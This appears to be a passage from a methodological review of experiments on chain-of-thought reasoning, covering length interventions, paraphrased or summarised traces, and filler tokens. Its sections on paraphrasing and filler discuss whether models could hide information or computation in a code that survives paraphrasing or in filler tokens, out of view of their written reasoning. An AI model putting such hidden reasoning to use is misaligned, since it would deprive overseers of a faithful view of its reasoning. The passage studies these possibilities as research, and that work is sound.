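| Request for brevity | Asks for a short answer or gives a word limit in the prompt | The style and format of the answer |
| Effort setting | Chooses a level, such as low or high, that the developer offers | Anything the developer trained the model to do at that level |
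| Token limit | Stops the trace at a set length, ideally with a forced answer | Whether the reasoning reaches a conclusion |
| Added "Wait" | Inserts the word where the model was about to stop | The content, since the word invites doubt and checking |
| Step budget | Asks for a certain number of numbered steps | How much the model puts into each step |
| Choice among samples | Sorts finished attempts by length | Nothing within any attempt |

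Choosing among samples is selection, not intervention. In the other methods, the experimenter intervenes by changing a sentence in the prompt, changing a setting, cutting the trace or adding a word. Each of these may affect other things besides the length of the trace.

Models sometimes do not adjust their trace length when instructed to. Marjanović and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 struggled to keep to token budgets stated in the prompt. In such cases, an experimenter can compare attempts by the requested length, which measures the effect of the request. Comparing them by the length the model actually produced would reintroduce confounding.

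A token limit is more reliable, though it affects only the traces that would have exceeded it. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 1,388 tokens with ample room. Marjanović and colleagues stopped it at limits between 64 and 1,024 tokens and made it answer. They could cut its output by nearly half without much loss of accuracy. Their method is early answering at a fixed number of tokens instead of a fixed fraction of the trace. The result fits the finding that answers to easy problems settle early.

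Early experiments seemed to show that length itself improves performance. In 2024 Jin and colleagues lengthened the reasoning in the prompt's worked examples, and accuracy rose on eight sets of questions. Even incorrect reasoning could help if it was long enough. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026), Wang and Reid point out that longer examples also change the kind of trace the model writes, and that some of the added text, such as a self-check, may have helped through its content. In 2025 Muennighoff and colleagues made models continue reasoning by adding "Wait", and reported better results. Feng and colleagues cite later studies from the same year in which adding the word repeatedly helped at first and then lowered accuracy. They also cite one in which suppressing the word shortened traces without harming performance.

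Developers can also set length through training, but this changes the model as well as the trace. When He and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers and added a bonus for longer outputs, the outputs grew, but later in training the extra text became increasingly repetitive. When they rewarded short outputs instead, Qwen3-4B's traces shrank and then grew again, mostly on questions it got wrong. Hassid and colleagues trained three versions of a model, each on 1,000 traces, using the shortest, a random or the longest of ten attempts at each problem. Average accuracy in mathematics was 57.9% with the shortest traces, 56.3% with random ones and 56.0% with the longest. The differences are small, and the shortest traces were probably also more often correct, which could have helped by itself.

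### Brief answers from large models

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) studied the 115 problems, out of 1,485 from standard benchmarks, on which small models beat large ones. Hakim gave these problems to three small and four large models, none of them reasoning models, using three kinds of prompt. The ordinary prompt mostly contained just the problem. Depending on the task, the brief prompt asked for a solution in under 50 words, a yes or no with a reason in ten words, or a letter and one sentence. The third prompt asked for only the answer.

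| Prompt | Large models | Small models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 84.4% |
| Brief | 66.5% | 81.3% |
| Answer only | 61.7% | 69.5% |

The median output of the large models fell from 197 tokens to 78 with the brief prompt and 57 with the answer-only prompt. Hakim concludes that large models make errors by elaborating too much, and that brevity reveals abilities they don't show with ordinary prompts.

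Hakim's choice of problems exaggerates the gain. The problems were chosen because large models had failed on them and small models had done well. The models' output was deterministic, so the ordinary prompt reproduced much the same failures. Almost any new wording could change a model's answers, and changing a wrong answer can't lower its score. The small models' scores, which started high, fell slightly. Testing a reworded prompt that did not mention length would show how much of the 26-point gain comes from this selection. Hakim acknowledges a related bias. The four large models did unusually badly on these problems to begin with, so the fall in the gap between large and small models, from 44.2 points to 14.8, is an upper bound.

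Another difficulty is that, for multiple-choice questions, only the brief prompt asked for a letter as the answer, and the scoring program counted an answer as wrong if it found no clear choice. The yes-or-no questions make a useful comparison because their ordinary prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No". Their brief prompt invited a longer reply, and the gap stayed about the same, at 23.5 points before and 24.3 after. Hakim's explanation is that elaboration helps on these questions because they require the model to combine sentences from a passage. A cap of 512 tokens may also have cut off some of the longest ordinary answers.

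The comparison between the brief and answer-only prompts is fairer, since both were new to the models and both specified a format. A few words of reasoning raised the large models' scores by about 5 points and the small models' by about 12. The large models gained over 20 points even without reasoning, so the experiment provides little evidence about how long a useful trace should be.

### Token limits on questions about beliefs

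*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. The hardest test set, HiToM, contains stories in which people move objects and leave rooms. A question might ask where Anna thinks that Ben thinks a pumpkin is, with up to four levels of nesting. Qwen3-8B scored 0.481 with its reasoning mode on and 0.558 with it off. Its score rose to 0.706 when the researchers stopped the trace after 1,500 tokens and made the model answer. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.838 at its lowest effort setting and 0.693 at its highest. On two easier test sets, the effort setting barely changed its score.

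Gong and colleagues interpret this as a collapse of slow thinking, in which prolonged reasoning about other minds replaces good first guesses. But they capped the output of most models at 2,048 tokens by default, so some long traces may have ended without an answer. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, about the length of 2,048 tokens of English text. The larger Qwen3-32B did best with a limit of 2,000 tokens, which would barely shorten a trace already capped at 2,048 but would guarantee an answer. Missing answers could therefore account for much of the improvement. They could even explain the result for o3, if the cap included its hidden reasoning.

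Another experiment has the same weakness. Gong and colleagues ended the reasoning when a model was about to write "wait" for the third time, and told it to answer intuitively. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score on HiToM rose from 0.571 to 0.701, but Qwen3-32B's rose only from 0.680 to 0.682. Some reasoning clearly helped on these questions, since Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off improved from 0.525 to 0.647 when prompted to work step by step. Repeating the tests with a much higher cap would show whether long traces really cause errors here or are just cut off by the cap.

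### Step budgets in programming

Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, changed the number of steps instead of the number of tokens. They gave six reasoning models 100 Python programming tasks, 14 of them classed as hard, and had the models reason in numbered steps. The models wrote about six steps per task. The researchers then asked each model for 10% to 100% more steps on tasks it had failed and progressively fewer on tasks it had solved.

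In one case, going from six steps to nine turned a failure into a success, because the model now handled a missing file, an empty file and columns that did not contain numbers. In another, going from seven steps to four left out reading and writing files, and the program failed. The models did not improve steadily as steps were added. Two of Google's Gemini models did best with 50–60% more steps, and DeepSeek-R1 with about 80% more. On ordinary tasks the models could often manage with 10–30% fewer steps, but on hard tasks most of them failed after a 10% cut.

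Chance alone could produce much of this pattern, because Xue and colleagues lengthened only failed attempts and shortened only successful ones. If a model solves a task on half its attempts, an identical second attempt would reverse about half of its failures and half of its successes, and these reversals would look like effects of adding or removing steps. Repeating each task with the number of steps unchanged would provide a baseline for comparison. In a separate test, Xue and colleagues did find that o3-mini could correct earlier failures without any guidance.

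The results on hard tasks also come from very few cases, since each model solved only two to five of the 14 tasks (14% to 36%). A 10% cut is hard to interpret too, because removing one step from a list of six cuts it by 17%. The prompt also imposed the numbered-step format. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long trace of their own as well, which a step budget may not affect.

### The same plan at two lengths

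Natural traces avoid the side effects of prompts, limits and added words, but confounding makes them hard to interpret. Wang and Reid tried to remove the confounding while keeping the natural text. They had 25 models answer each question many times, then paired a shorter and a longer attempt by the same model at the same question. The longer attempt had to have at least 1.5 times as many tokens, and both had to follow the same plan. After the researchers masked the numbers, a language model judged whether the plans matched. On GSM8K, the two traces also had to perform the same operations in the same structure. The design therefore excludes pairs in which one attempt is direct and the other starts badly and changes course.

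The result for each model is the difference

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy of the longer traces} - \text{accuracy of the shorter traces}$$

Suppose a model produces 400 pairs of attempts, each with a longer and a shorter trace. Both attempts are right in 360 pairs and both are wrong in 18. Only the longer attempt is right in 10, and only the shorter in 12. Then Δ = (10 − 12)/400 = −0.005, or half a percentage point in favour of the shorter traces. Pairs where both attempts are right or both are wrong don't affect the numerator, so if a model already solves most problems with short traces, there are few errors for longer traces to correct.

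The figure of −0.005 is also the actual result for 13 independently trained reasoning models on MATH-500, a selection of 500 competition problems. Its confidence interval runs from −0.010 to about zero. Wang and Reid had a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, check the pairing, with these results in percentage points:

| Models | Pairs approved by the first judge | Pairs approved by Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
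| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 | −2.4 |

The conclusion for the independently trained models holds with either judge. The conclusion for models without reasoning training is less certain, because longer traces made no clear difference with the first judge but did slightly worse with the second.

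Before Wang and Reid held the plan fixed, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.252 for Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode. With the plan fixed, the difference in accuracy between paired attempts was almost zero, which they describe as the disappearance of an apparent penalty for overthinking. But a correlation and a difference in accuracy are on different scales, so the two numbers do not show how much of the penalty disappeared. The pairing also holds the question fixed, and part of the original correlation may arise because harder questions lead to both longer traces and more wrong answers. One could separate the effects of the plan and the question by also pairing attempts at the same question that follow different plans.

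Longer traces helped in two cases. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, small models that DeepSeek trained on the traces of DeepSeek-R1, gained on MATH-500, and an 8-billion-parameter member gained 4.6 points on GSM8K. Similar models that other groups trained from the same starting point, with the same teacher and recipe, showed no effect, so Wang and Reid attribute the gain to a peculiarity of the released DeepSeek models. The evidence is stronger for the family as a whole than for its individual members, two of which showed no significant gain on their own. Models without reasoning training also gained on GSM8K, with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improving by 7.9 points.

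To find out what the extra text did, Wang and Reid had a language model label it without knowing which attempts were right. They then compared pairs in which only the longer attempt was right with pairs in which only the shorter one was. Elaboration and restatement were about equally common in both groups. Checking was more common in pairs where the longer attempt was right, both in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models and in the independently trained ones. In the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, putting an answer back into the problem to test it was also more common in those pairs. A second labelling model and two simple word counts showed differences in the same direction.

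This is reasonable evidence that the kind of extra text matters more than the amount, but it is again a correlation. A model may check its work more often when the work is going well. The result for the independently trained models is more puzzling. If checks corrected some of their answers while the average effect of length was about zero, something else in the longer traces must have made about as many answers wrong.

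### Rewritten traces

In their second experiment, Wang and Reid varied the length of the traces directly. They took traces from four models, three from the Qwen family and OLMo-2-7B from the institute AllenAI, and had a language model write a concise and a wordy version of each, keeping the facts, operations and intermediate results the same. They replaced the numbers in both versions with placeholders so the model could not just copy the result. Then they added "The answer is" and had the model that had produced the trace complete the sentence.

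To check that the versions matched, the researchers used a language model as judge and a program that compared the calculations, which worked only for arithmetic and algebra. With the judge's check, the wordy version typically raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points, and many of these gains were too small to distinguish from zero. With the program's check, the estimates were three to four times as large. Neither check was neutral, because the program rejected more of the wordy versions and the judge approved them more readily.

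Wang and Reid report that the wordy version did better in 25 of 32 combinations of model and task according to at least one check. Even if length had no effect and each check's result were a coin toss, about 21 of the 32 would still come out positive, because both checks applied in 20 of the combinations, giving each of those two chances of a positive result. Both checks showed a gain in 12 of those 20.

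Results outside arithmetic varied widely. In a task that required joining letters from several words, the wordy version raised OLMo's accuracy by 27.6 points. In a task that required tracking a coin through a series of flips, it raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 16.4 points but lowered the accuracy of the related Qwen3-30B-A3B by 20.6. Differences this large between related models suggest that the wording of the rewrites, and not just their length, affected accuracy.

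It also mattered which model wrote the wordy versions. OLMo gained 0.6 points on GSM8K from its own and 4.1 from those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Qwen's versions were also longer, so better prose may not be the only reason for the larger gain. When the numbers were masked more strictly, the advantage of wordy versions roughly tripled. In the paper's example, a boy has 6 toys, gets 8 more, gives away 5 and doubles the rest. Without its numbers, the concise version is a row of placeholders joined by arithmetic signs, while the wordy one still describes what happens to the toys. The wordy version therefore gives the model more information, so the test no longer isolates length. Wang and Reid treat this result as a stress test, not as an estimate of the ordinary effect.

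Wang and Reid ran a simpler experiment that better shows how little text can be enough. They had a model rewrite correct solutions to GSM8K problems at several lengths and gave the rewrites to six models. The shortest version, about 19 words, raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points compared with no reasoning. Lengthening it to 285 words added 33 points for the weakest model, which had scored 48% with the short version, and 2 points for the strongest, which had scored 97%. Irrelevant padding produced little or none of this gain. On general-knowledge questions, two of the four models tested did worse with the longest version than with the shortest. Models showed no detectable loss of accuracy when given their own traces cut from about 300 words to 27 with the calculation intact.

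All these rewrites are off-policy. In a pilot test, Wang and Reid checked whether the tested model would have started the way the wordy rewrites do, and it rejected the first token of all 335. The rewrite experiments therefore show how models perform when they read long or short explanations, while the natural pairs show how they perform when they write at length. In both cases, repeating a calculation in more words adds little for a capable model.

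### Trying another plan

Extra reasoning might help mainly by letting a model give up on one plan and try another. If so, holding the plan fixed removes the effect that researchers hope to find. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems with its first plan, and would solve another 15 by a different route if it had more tokens. Allowing longer traces then raises accuracy by 15 points. But a short trace that stops after the first plan and a long one that goes on to a second are not a matching pair, so Wang and Reid's method would exclude them. The method could therefore find no effect of length despite this gain.

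In mediation analysis terms, the plan is a mediator between length and accuracy, since more room for reasoning can change the plan, and the plan changes the answer. Wang and Reid hold the plan fixed, so they estimate something like the direct effect of length. This is the right quantity for testing whether wordiness helps, and they state their conclusion in terms of a fixed plan. It doesn't establish whether a model should reason for longer. Bulut's fresh attempts, in which one small model needed thousands of tokens for many problems, are more relevant to that question.

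Wang and Reid still had a good reason to exclude traces with false starts. Including them would make length look harmful even if changing plans was the best thing the model could have done. Their method does allow for checking the result within a single plan, which is an important use of extra tokens.

Feng and colleagues provide some evidence on what a change of plan costs. They took wrong traces from two models, found a branch of reasoning that the model had abandoned, and let the model continue either from the end of that branch or from just before it. They ran eight continuations of each, with no limit on tokens, and recorded how many reached the right answer:

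| Model | Branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | First | 28.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Last | 16.5% | 27.3% |

An idea evidently still influences the model after the model has abandoned it. The effect may be smaller in ordinary traces, because Feng and colleagues used only traces that had ended in a wrong answer, which are likely to contain the most misleading branches.

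The table compares a model that has spent text on a bad idea with one that has not, so it does not show that the model would have done better to keep its first plan. A model has no way to identify bad ideas in advance. Even with the failed branch left in, 10% to 28% of continuations from traces that had originally ended in a wrong answer reached the right one. A direct test would stop the model just after it abandons a plan and randomly assign it either to answer at once or to be allowed to continue. The difference in accuracy would then reflect any benefit of a new plan as well as the harm done by the old one.

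## Replacing the trace with a paraphrase, a summary or filler

An experimenter can also replace a trace, or its opening, with a paraphrase, a summary or filler. A paraphrase keeps the trace's meaning and rough length, a summary keeps its main steps, and filler keeps only its length. Suppose a school has 12 boxes of 8 pencils, throws away 5 broken pencils and divides the rest equally among 7 classes. How many pencils does each class get?

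| Version | Text before the answer | What a comparison with the original tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | There are 12 × 8 = 96 pencils. Wait, 5 are broken, so 96 − 5 = 91 are usable. Now I divide 91 by 7. | |
| Paraphrase | Twelve boxes of eight hold 96 pencils. Without the 5 broken ones there are 91, which 7 classes share. | Whether the exact wording matters |
| Summary | 96 pencils, 91 usable, 7 classes. | Whether the text between the results matters |
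| Filler | A row of dots as long as the original | Whether the content matters at all |

Every version ends before the answer, 13, so the model still has to do the division. Comparing filler with an empty trace shows whether extra tokens help by themselves. But each replacement changes more than it should. This paraphrase, for instance, omits the word "Wait", which could affect what a model writes next.

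### Training on paraphrased traces

A model could in principle hide information in the form of its text. For example, it might use a bulleted list to encode one intermediate result and a numbered list to encode another, then use that information later. Lanham and colleagues found no sign of this in the short traces they studied in 2023, but reinforcement learning could have taught newer models to do it.

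In 2025, Anthropic tested whether a reasoning model's traces work because of such a code in their wording, in an experiment reported as *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* The researchers collected 10,000 traces with correct answers to mathematics problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. They trained the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not yet learned to reason at length, on either the originals or the paraphrases. If the traces relied on a code, training on the paraphrases should have led to lower accuracy. Accuracy on MATH was almost the same with both.

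Weaker base models did much worse overall, but they also did about equally well with either set. Paraphrasing the traces in separate chunks, which made their style less consistent, lowered accuracy slightly. The researchers also trained models on empty traces and on traces that were just the numbers from 1 to 3,000. These models did poorly, so the benefit came from something in the original traces that paraphrasing preserves.

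A paraphrase might preserve a code, or turn it into another that a model can still read. The researchers tried to prevent this by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet rules for a standard style and sampling its output at random. A harder objection is that the experiment measures how well a model learns from traces, but the original question was how the first model used them. The first model could have relied on a code even if its trained copy managed with the visible reasoning alone. Training can succeed even with traces that make no sense for the problem. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems still solved 82% of problems like those in their training, though none of the traces they wrote were valid.

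The paraphrases also changed more than the wording. In one trace, the model correctly finds that the cosecant of 330° is −2 and then stops to double-check. The paraphrase reads "This is wrong" at the same point. A model trained on such paraphrases learned to reject correct values in its own traces. Its accuracy on MATH evidently held up despite this, at least when it had 10,000 examples to learn the new style from.

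### Paraphrasing while the model writes

A more direct method would be to paraphrase each paragraph as the model writes it, before the model can read it back. But this requires the model to write in separate pieces, which can itself lower accuracy. In an exploratory test, Anthropic's researchers asked the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without paraphrasing them, and accuracy on MATH fell by 7 points. If splitting and paraphrasing together lowered accuracy by 9 points, paraphrasing would account for only about 2 of them, but an experimenter who compared the result with ordinary reasoning would attribute all 9 to paraphrasing.

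In the discussion of the experiment, one commenter proposed training Claude with a paraphraser that constantly intervenes. Paraphrased text would then no longer be unfamiliar to the model, but the model might learn a code that survives paraphrasing. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes an extreme version of such a code, in which a separate small model translates arbitrary data into sentences that encode it in their meaning. The paper still recommends that AI companies measure how well their models tolerate paraphrasing, and warns that today's models may already lack the stronger forms of this tolerance.

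Interrupting the model only once avoids the repeated splitting. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, cut traces from nine open reasoning models after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of their length, altered the text before the cut, and let the same model continue. They tried seven alterations:

- a paraphrase of everything before the cut
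- one further step by another model
- random characters in the last step
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong step
- a false mathematical fact
- the opening of a trace about an unrelated subject

The researchers used 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had solved before. For each altered trace, they sampled eight continuations and counted the model as robust if at least five were correct. The models usually recovered from each of the seven alterations. Paraphrasing the trace, which should have been among the most harmless alterations, lowered accuracy most consistently.

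Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to a loss of doubt. The share of sentences expressing doubt about the preceding reasoning was 15.3% in unaltered traces, 6.8% in the paraphrased text and 7.6% in the model's own continuation. The other alterations increased doubt. After the Wikipedia paragraph, which was about slavery in the United States, one model wrote "Wait" and returned to its two-digit number. A paraphrase doesn't interrupt the reasoning in this way, and the model continues in the paraphrase's more assertive tone.

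If the paraphrase did harm only by removing doubt, restoring some doubt should help. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" after the paraphrase raised the share of robust results by 3 points at the earliest cut and by almost nothing at the latest. Lost doubt may explain part of the harm, but the paraphrase also replaced the entire opening, up to 90% of the trace, while the other alterations affected only one step. Paraphrasing a single step would show whether the paraphrase did more harm than a false fact because of its wording or because of the amount of text it replaced.

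The same study reports that paraphrasing makes traces shorter. Seven of the nine models wrote 22% to 62% less, but the other two wrote 238% and 331% more, so the average over all nine is an increase of 28%. One of these two, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, produced traces more than four times as long after every alteration, so the cause may be stopping and restarting the model rather than the paraphrase. Restarting a model from an unaltered opening would have settled this, but none of the seven conditions does so. The reductions are also uncertain, because the researchers subtract any text that an intervention inserts. For a paraphrase, that text could be the whole opening, which averages half the trace over the five cuts. Most of a 60% reduction would then come from the subtraction.

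A model might also behave differently because it notices that someone has tampered with its reasoning. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, warned four large open models about possible tampering, altered half of the traces and asked the models which ones had been changed. For paraphrased openings, their accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. Even when the models knew that one step was a paraphrase, they found it only a few per cent of the time, though they located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. Paraphrasing is therefore unlikely to do harm by making models openly suspicious, although a model can still adopt the style of a text without recognising that the text isn't its own.

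### Condensed versions of a model's own trace

Many researchers train models to write shorter traces, but few give a model a summary of the trace it has just written and measure the accuracy of its answer. Wang and Reid did this by cutting traces from about 300 words to 27 while keeping the calculations intact, and they detected no loss of accuracy.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, deleted steps instead of rewording them. They scored each step by its token entropy, which is low when the model could easily predict the next token. They then replaced the 80% of steps with the lowest scores by a marker for skipped text, returned the result to the model and had it write only the final answer. These are the accuracies with the full trace and with the pruned one:

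| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.2% → 88.2% | 63.3% → 56.7% | 35.7% → 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 84.4% → 82.2% | 65.5% → 58.6% | 58.6% → 51.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% → 91.1% | 79.3% → 81.5% | 76.9% → 76.0% |

The predictable steps were short, so removing 80% of them removed only 27% to 45% of the tokens. On GSM8K, the two DeepSeek models lost less than 2% of their tokens, so their accuracy gains of 1 to 2 points mean little. The AIME results depend on a few problems. The three clear drops in accuracy each fit a loss of two problems, and Qwen's apparent gain fits a change from 23 of 29 to 22 of 27, so its two figures don't cover the same problems.

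On 50 other problems, Li and colleagues found that accuracy stayed level until they had removed 80% of the low-entropy steps. It fell when they removed steps at random, and fell immediately when they removed high-entropy steps. They removed the same number of steps in each comparison, but not the same amount of text. Removing 80% of steps at random takes out about 80% of the tokens, roughly twice as many as removing the same number of low-entropy steps. A control that removed equal numbers of tokens would be fairer.

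They also offer a theoretical reason why predictable steps are safe to delete:

$$I(S_j; A \mid \text{all other steps}) \le H(S_j \mid \text{earlier steps})$$

The left side is the information that step Sⱼ provides about the answer A once the other steps are known, and H is the entropy of the step. If the model was certain to write the step, the step adds no information, but it can still save computation. In the pencil problem, "96 − 5 = 91" is entirely predictable from what precedes it, but a model that can't do both the subtraction and the division in a single forward pass still needs the 91 written out.

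*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) includes a better control. Its model works through a problem in stages, carrying forward a summary of its reasoning. The control replaces the summary with a verbatim copy of the most recent reasoning, under the same token limit. Both conditions shorten the context, so a difference in accuracy reflects what the text contains. On mathematics problems of intermediate difficulty, a model trained to write summaries did better with them than with copies, and reached its first answer earlier. It also did better with these summaries than with those it wrote before training. Which material is kept evidently matters, though training may also have taught the model to make progress on the problem while it summarises.

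### Summaries that state or repair the answer

If the pencil summary ended with "so 13 each", the model could copy the 13, and we couldn't tell from its accuracy whether it needed the rest. Summaries tend to include the answer because it is usually the most important thing in a trace. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) uses a format in which each stretch of exploration ends with a short block of conclusions, and the last block may well contain the answer.

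The problem gets worse if the writer of the summary knows the answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models trained on traces whose writer could or could not see the correct answer. Models trained on traces from a writer who could see it learned the writer's habit of starting from the answer. They stated the correct answer within the first fifth of their own traces 45% to 49% of the time, compared with about 36% for the other models.

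Experimenters can search a supplied text for the answer. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) finds the first segment of a trace that states the full answer. For AIME, where every answer is a whole number, a program looks for that number standing alone. This could produce false matches, since a number such as 12 can appear in a derivation for other reasons. For multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, a language model judges where the answer first appears, and for the puzzles it also records when each cell of the solution grid first appears. Tracking individual cells is useful for summaries, which can reveal most of an answer without stating all of it.

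A summariser may also repair the reasoning. If the original trace contained 96 − 5 = 81, a capable summariser might write 91 without comment, and the model would then do better with the summary than with its own trace. Some methods encourage such repairs by design. *CRISP* (2026) describes a compressor that chooses among possible edits partly by how much each one raises the probability of the correct answer. Its output may be good training material, but it isn't a neutral record of what the model wrote. Summarising traces that ended in wrong answers can help detect repairs, because a neutral summary should lead the model to the same wrong answer about as often as the full trace does.

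Even a clean summary can seem sufficient because the model finishes the work after reading it. A model trained with the method in *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025) mostly used its short traces to plan the solution and did the calculations in its final output. Reasoning models commonly write a brief solution before the answer, and this may have happened in Li and colleagues' test too. Limiting the output to the answer alone would prevent it.

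### Filler before and after 2023

Filler seemed useless in 2023. Lanham and colleagues found no gain from dots, and Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, found the same for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 with text such as "a b c d e". The next year, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* showed that small models could learn to use dots, but only with training designed for the purpose and on tasks that split into parts a network can compute in parallel. Another approach, which *Thinking Without Words* (2026) reviews, adds pause tokens to a model's vocabulary. These helped models trained with them from the start, but gave mixed results when developers added them later.

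Greenblatt then found that many recent models benefit without any such training. The gain for Claude Opus 4.5 on competition problems, from 45% to 51%, was one result among many in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. He also gave 17 models arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations and required an immediate answer. The prompt held the problem once, the problem followed by a count to 100, or ten copies of the problem. These are some of the results:

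| Model | Problem once | With count to 100 | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 14.2% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% |

The oldest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, which improved from 19.2% to 21.9% on the competition problems when given each one five times. Repeating the problem generally worked at least as well as counting, and more reliably in weaker models. But repeats are not pure filler, because a model processes each token using only the text before it. The start of the first copy is therefore processed without the end of the problem, while every token in the second copy has the whole problem before it.

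A commenter suggested that the prompt might cause the gain by signalling that a correct answer was expected. Greenblatt tested this on the competition problems with Opus 4.5. When the prompt mentioned filler for extra space but none followed, accuracy was 45.8%, practically the same as without filler. With filler that the prompt didn't explain, accuracy was 50.4%. Calling the numbers "distractor tokens" made no difference either. The gain evidently came from the tokens rather than from what the prompt said about them.

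Opus 4.5 did about equally well with counting, dots and dummy Latin text as filler. Other models are much more sensitive to the type of filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 17 kinds on Qwen3-235B. Random numbers and the digits of pi lowered its accuracy on four-digit multiplication when the prompt had no worked examples, but raised it when there were ten. A larger Qwen model's accuracy fell from about 90% to nearly zero after lists of animals, fruits or colours, because it switched from short answers to long ones.

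They also tested 13 recent models with a count to 100 as filler. Opus 4.5 gained 11 points on arithmetic and 10 on multiplication, while GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either. The largest gain, 30 points on arithmetic for Claude Opus 4.6, is doubtful. The experimenters could not insert the filler into that model's reply themselves, and they warn that selection may have biased its results. The reported margins of error suggest that the comparison used only about 80 attempts with filler and 400 without, out of a possible 1,000. If the missing attempts were the harder ones, their absence could explain much of the gain.

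### What happens at the filler tokens

According to a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the positions that filler adds can help with a calculation only if they come after the question, because the model cannot use later tokens when it processes earlier ones. Brauer and colleagues confirmed this on their tasks. Filler before the question did not help, but filler after it raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, and from 54% to 72% on questions such as adding 93 to Mozart's age at death.

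To test whether the filler positions held anything specific to the question, the researchers copied the model's stored values at those positions from one problem to another. The two problems had the same number to add but different facts. In the model's ranking of possible next tokens, the other problem's answer typically rose from 96th place to 11th, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. With systems of equations, copying the values changed 35% of answers, but only 6% became the other problem's answer. The other changes may have occurred because copying disrupted the model's computation, not because it transferred a result.

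The internal values also suggest how computation over filler differs from written reasoning. Without filler, DeepSeek-V3 works through the equations from layer to layer at the answer position. With dots, the same intermediate results appear in the same order across layers, but are spread over many positions. When the model writes its reasoning, each result appears just before it is written. Dots seem to give a single pass more positions to compute over without making it deeper, which fits the theoretical limit on what they can do.

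A gain from filler doesn't prove that the model used the filler for hidden calculation. Baherwani and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B on multiplication without worked examples and blocked the filler tokens from attending to any earlier text. The gain persisted, even though the filler could no longer hold any calculation about the question. They suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention, or just moved the answer to a different position.

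### Content against extra computation

Filler seems to offer a simple way to divide up the benefit of a trace. If a is accuracy under each condition, then

$$a_{\text{trace}} - a_{\text{none}} = (a_{\text{filler}} - a_{\text{none}}) + (a_{\text{trace}} - a_{\text{filler}})$$

The first difference on the right is the effect of the extra tokens, and the second is the effect of the content. But filler may also confuse the model. If this lowers accuracy by 10 points, the estimated effect of extra tokens is 10 points too low and that of content 10 points too high. Ten copies of the problem, which like filler add many tokens, raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on arithmetic from 53% to 68%, but filler lowered it to 32%. The filler result alone would imply that extra tokens greatly reduce accuracy.

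*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found that a model's decisions depended strongly on its trace in a task outside mathematics. The model, Qwen3-8B, reads a group conversation and decides whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. With its reasoning mode off, it spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23% when it reasoned first. Keeping only the first half of the trace changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing the whole trace with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Nearly all the changes were from silence to speaking.

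They conclude that much of the effect of cutting a trace comes from disrupting its format, which pushes the model back towards its behaviour without reasoning. They measure the content's contribution as the difference between the two rates, 12.6 points. This is a fair estimate for the first half of the trace, provided that cutting and filler disrupt the format equally. It leaves out the second half, which is missing in both conditions.

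The second half of the trace may matter more. Mendi and Bent's predictions of the decision from the model's internal state were little better than those of a predictor based on the conversation's text until three-quarters of the way through the trace, but they were almost perfect by the end (AUROC 0.976). Cutting the trace at the halfway point therefore removes the part in which the decision forms, and many of the 27.7% of decisions that changed may have changed because that content was missing. Keeping the first half and replacing the second with neutral text would help distinguish between the two explanations.

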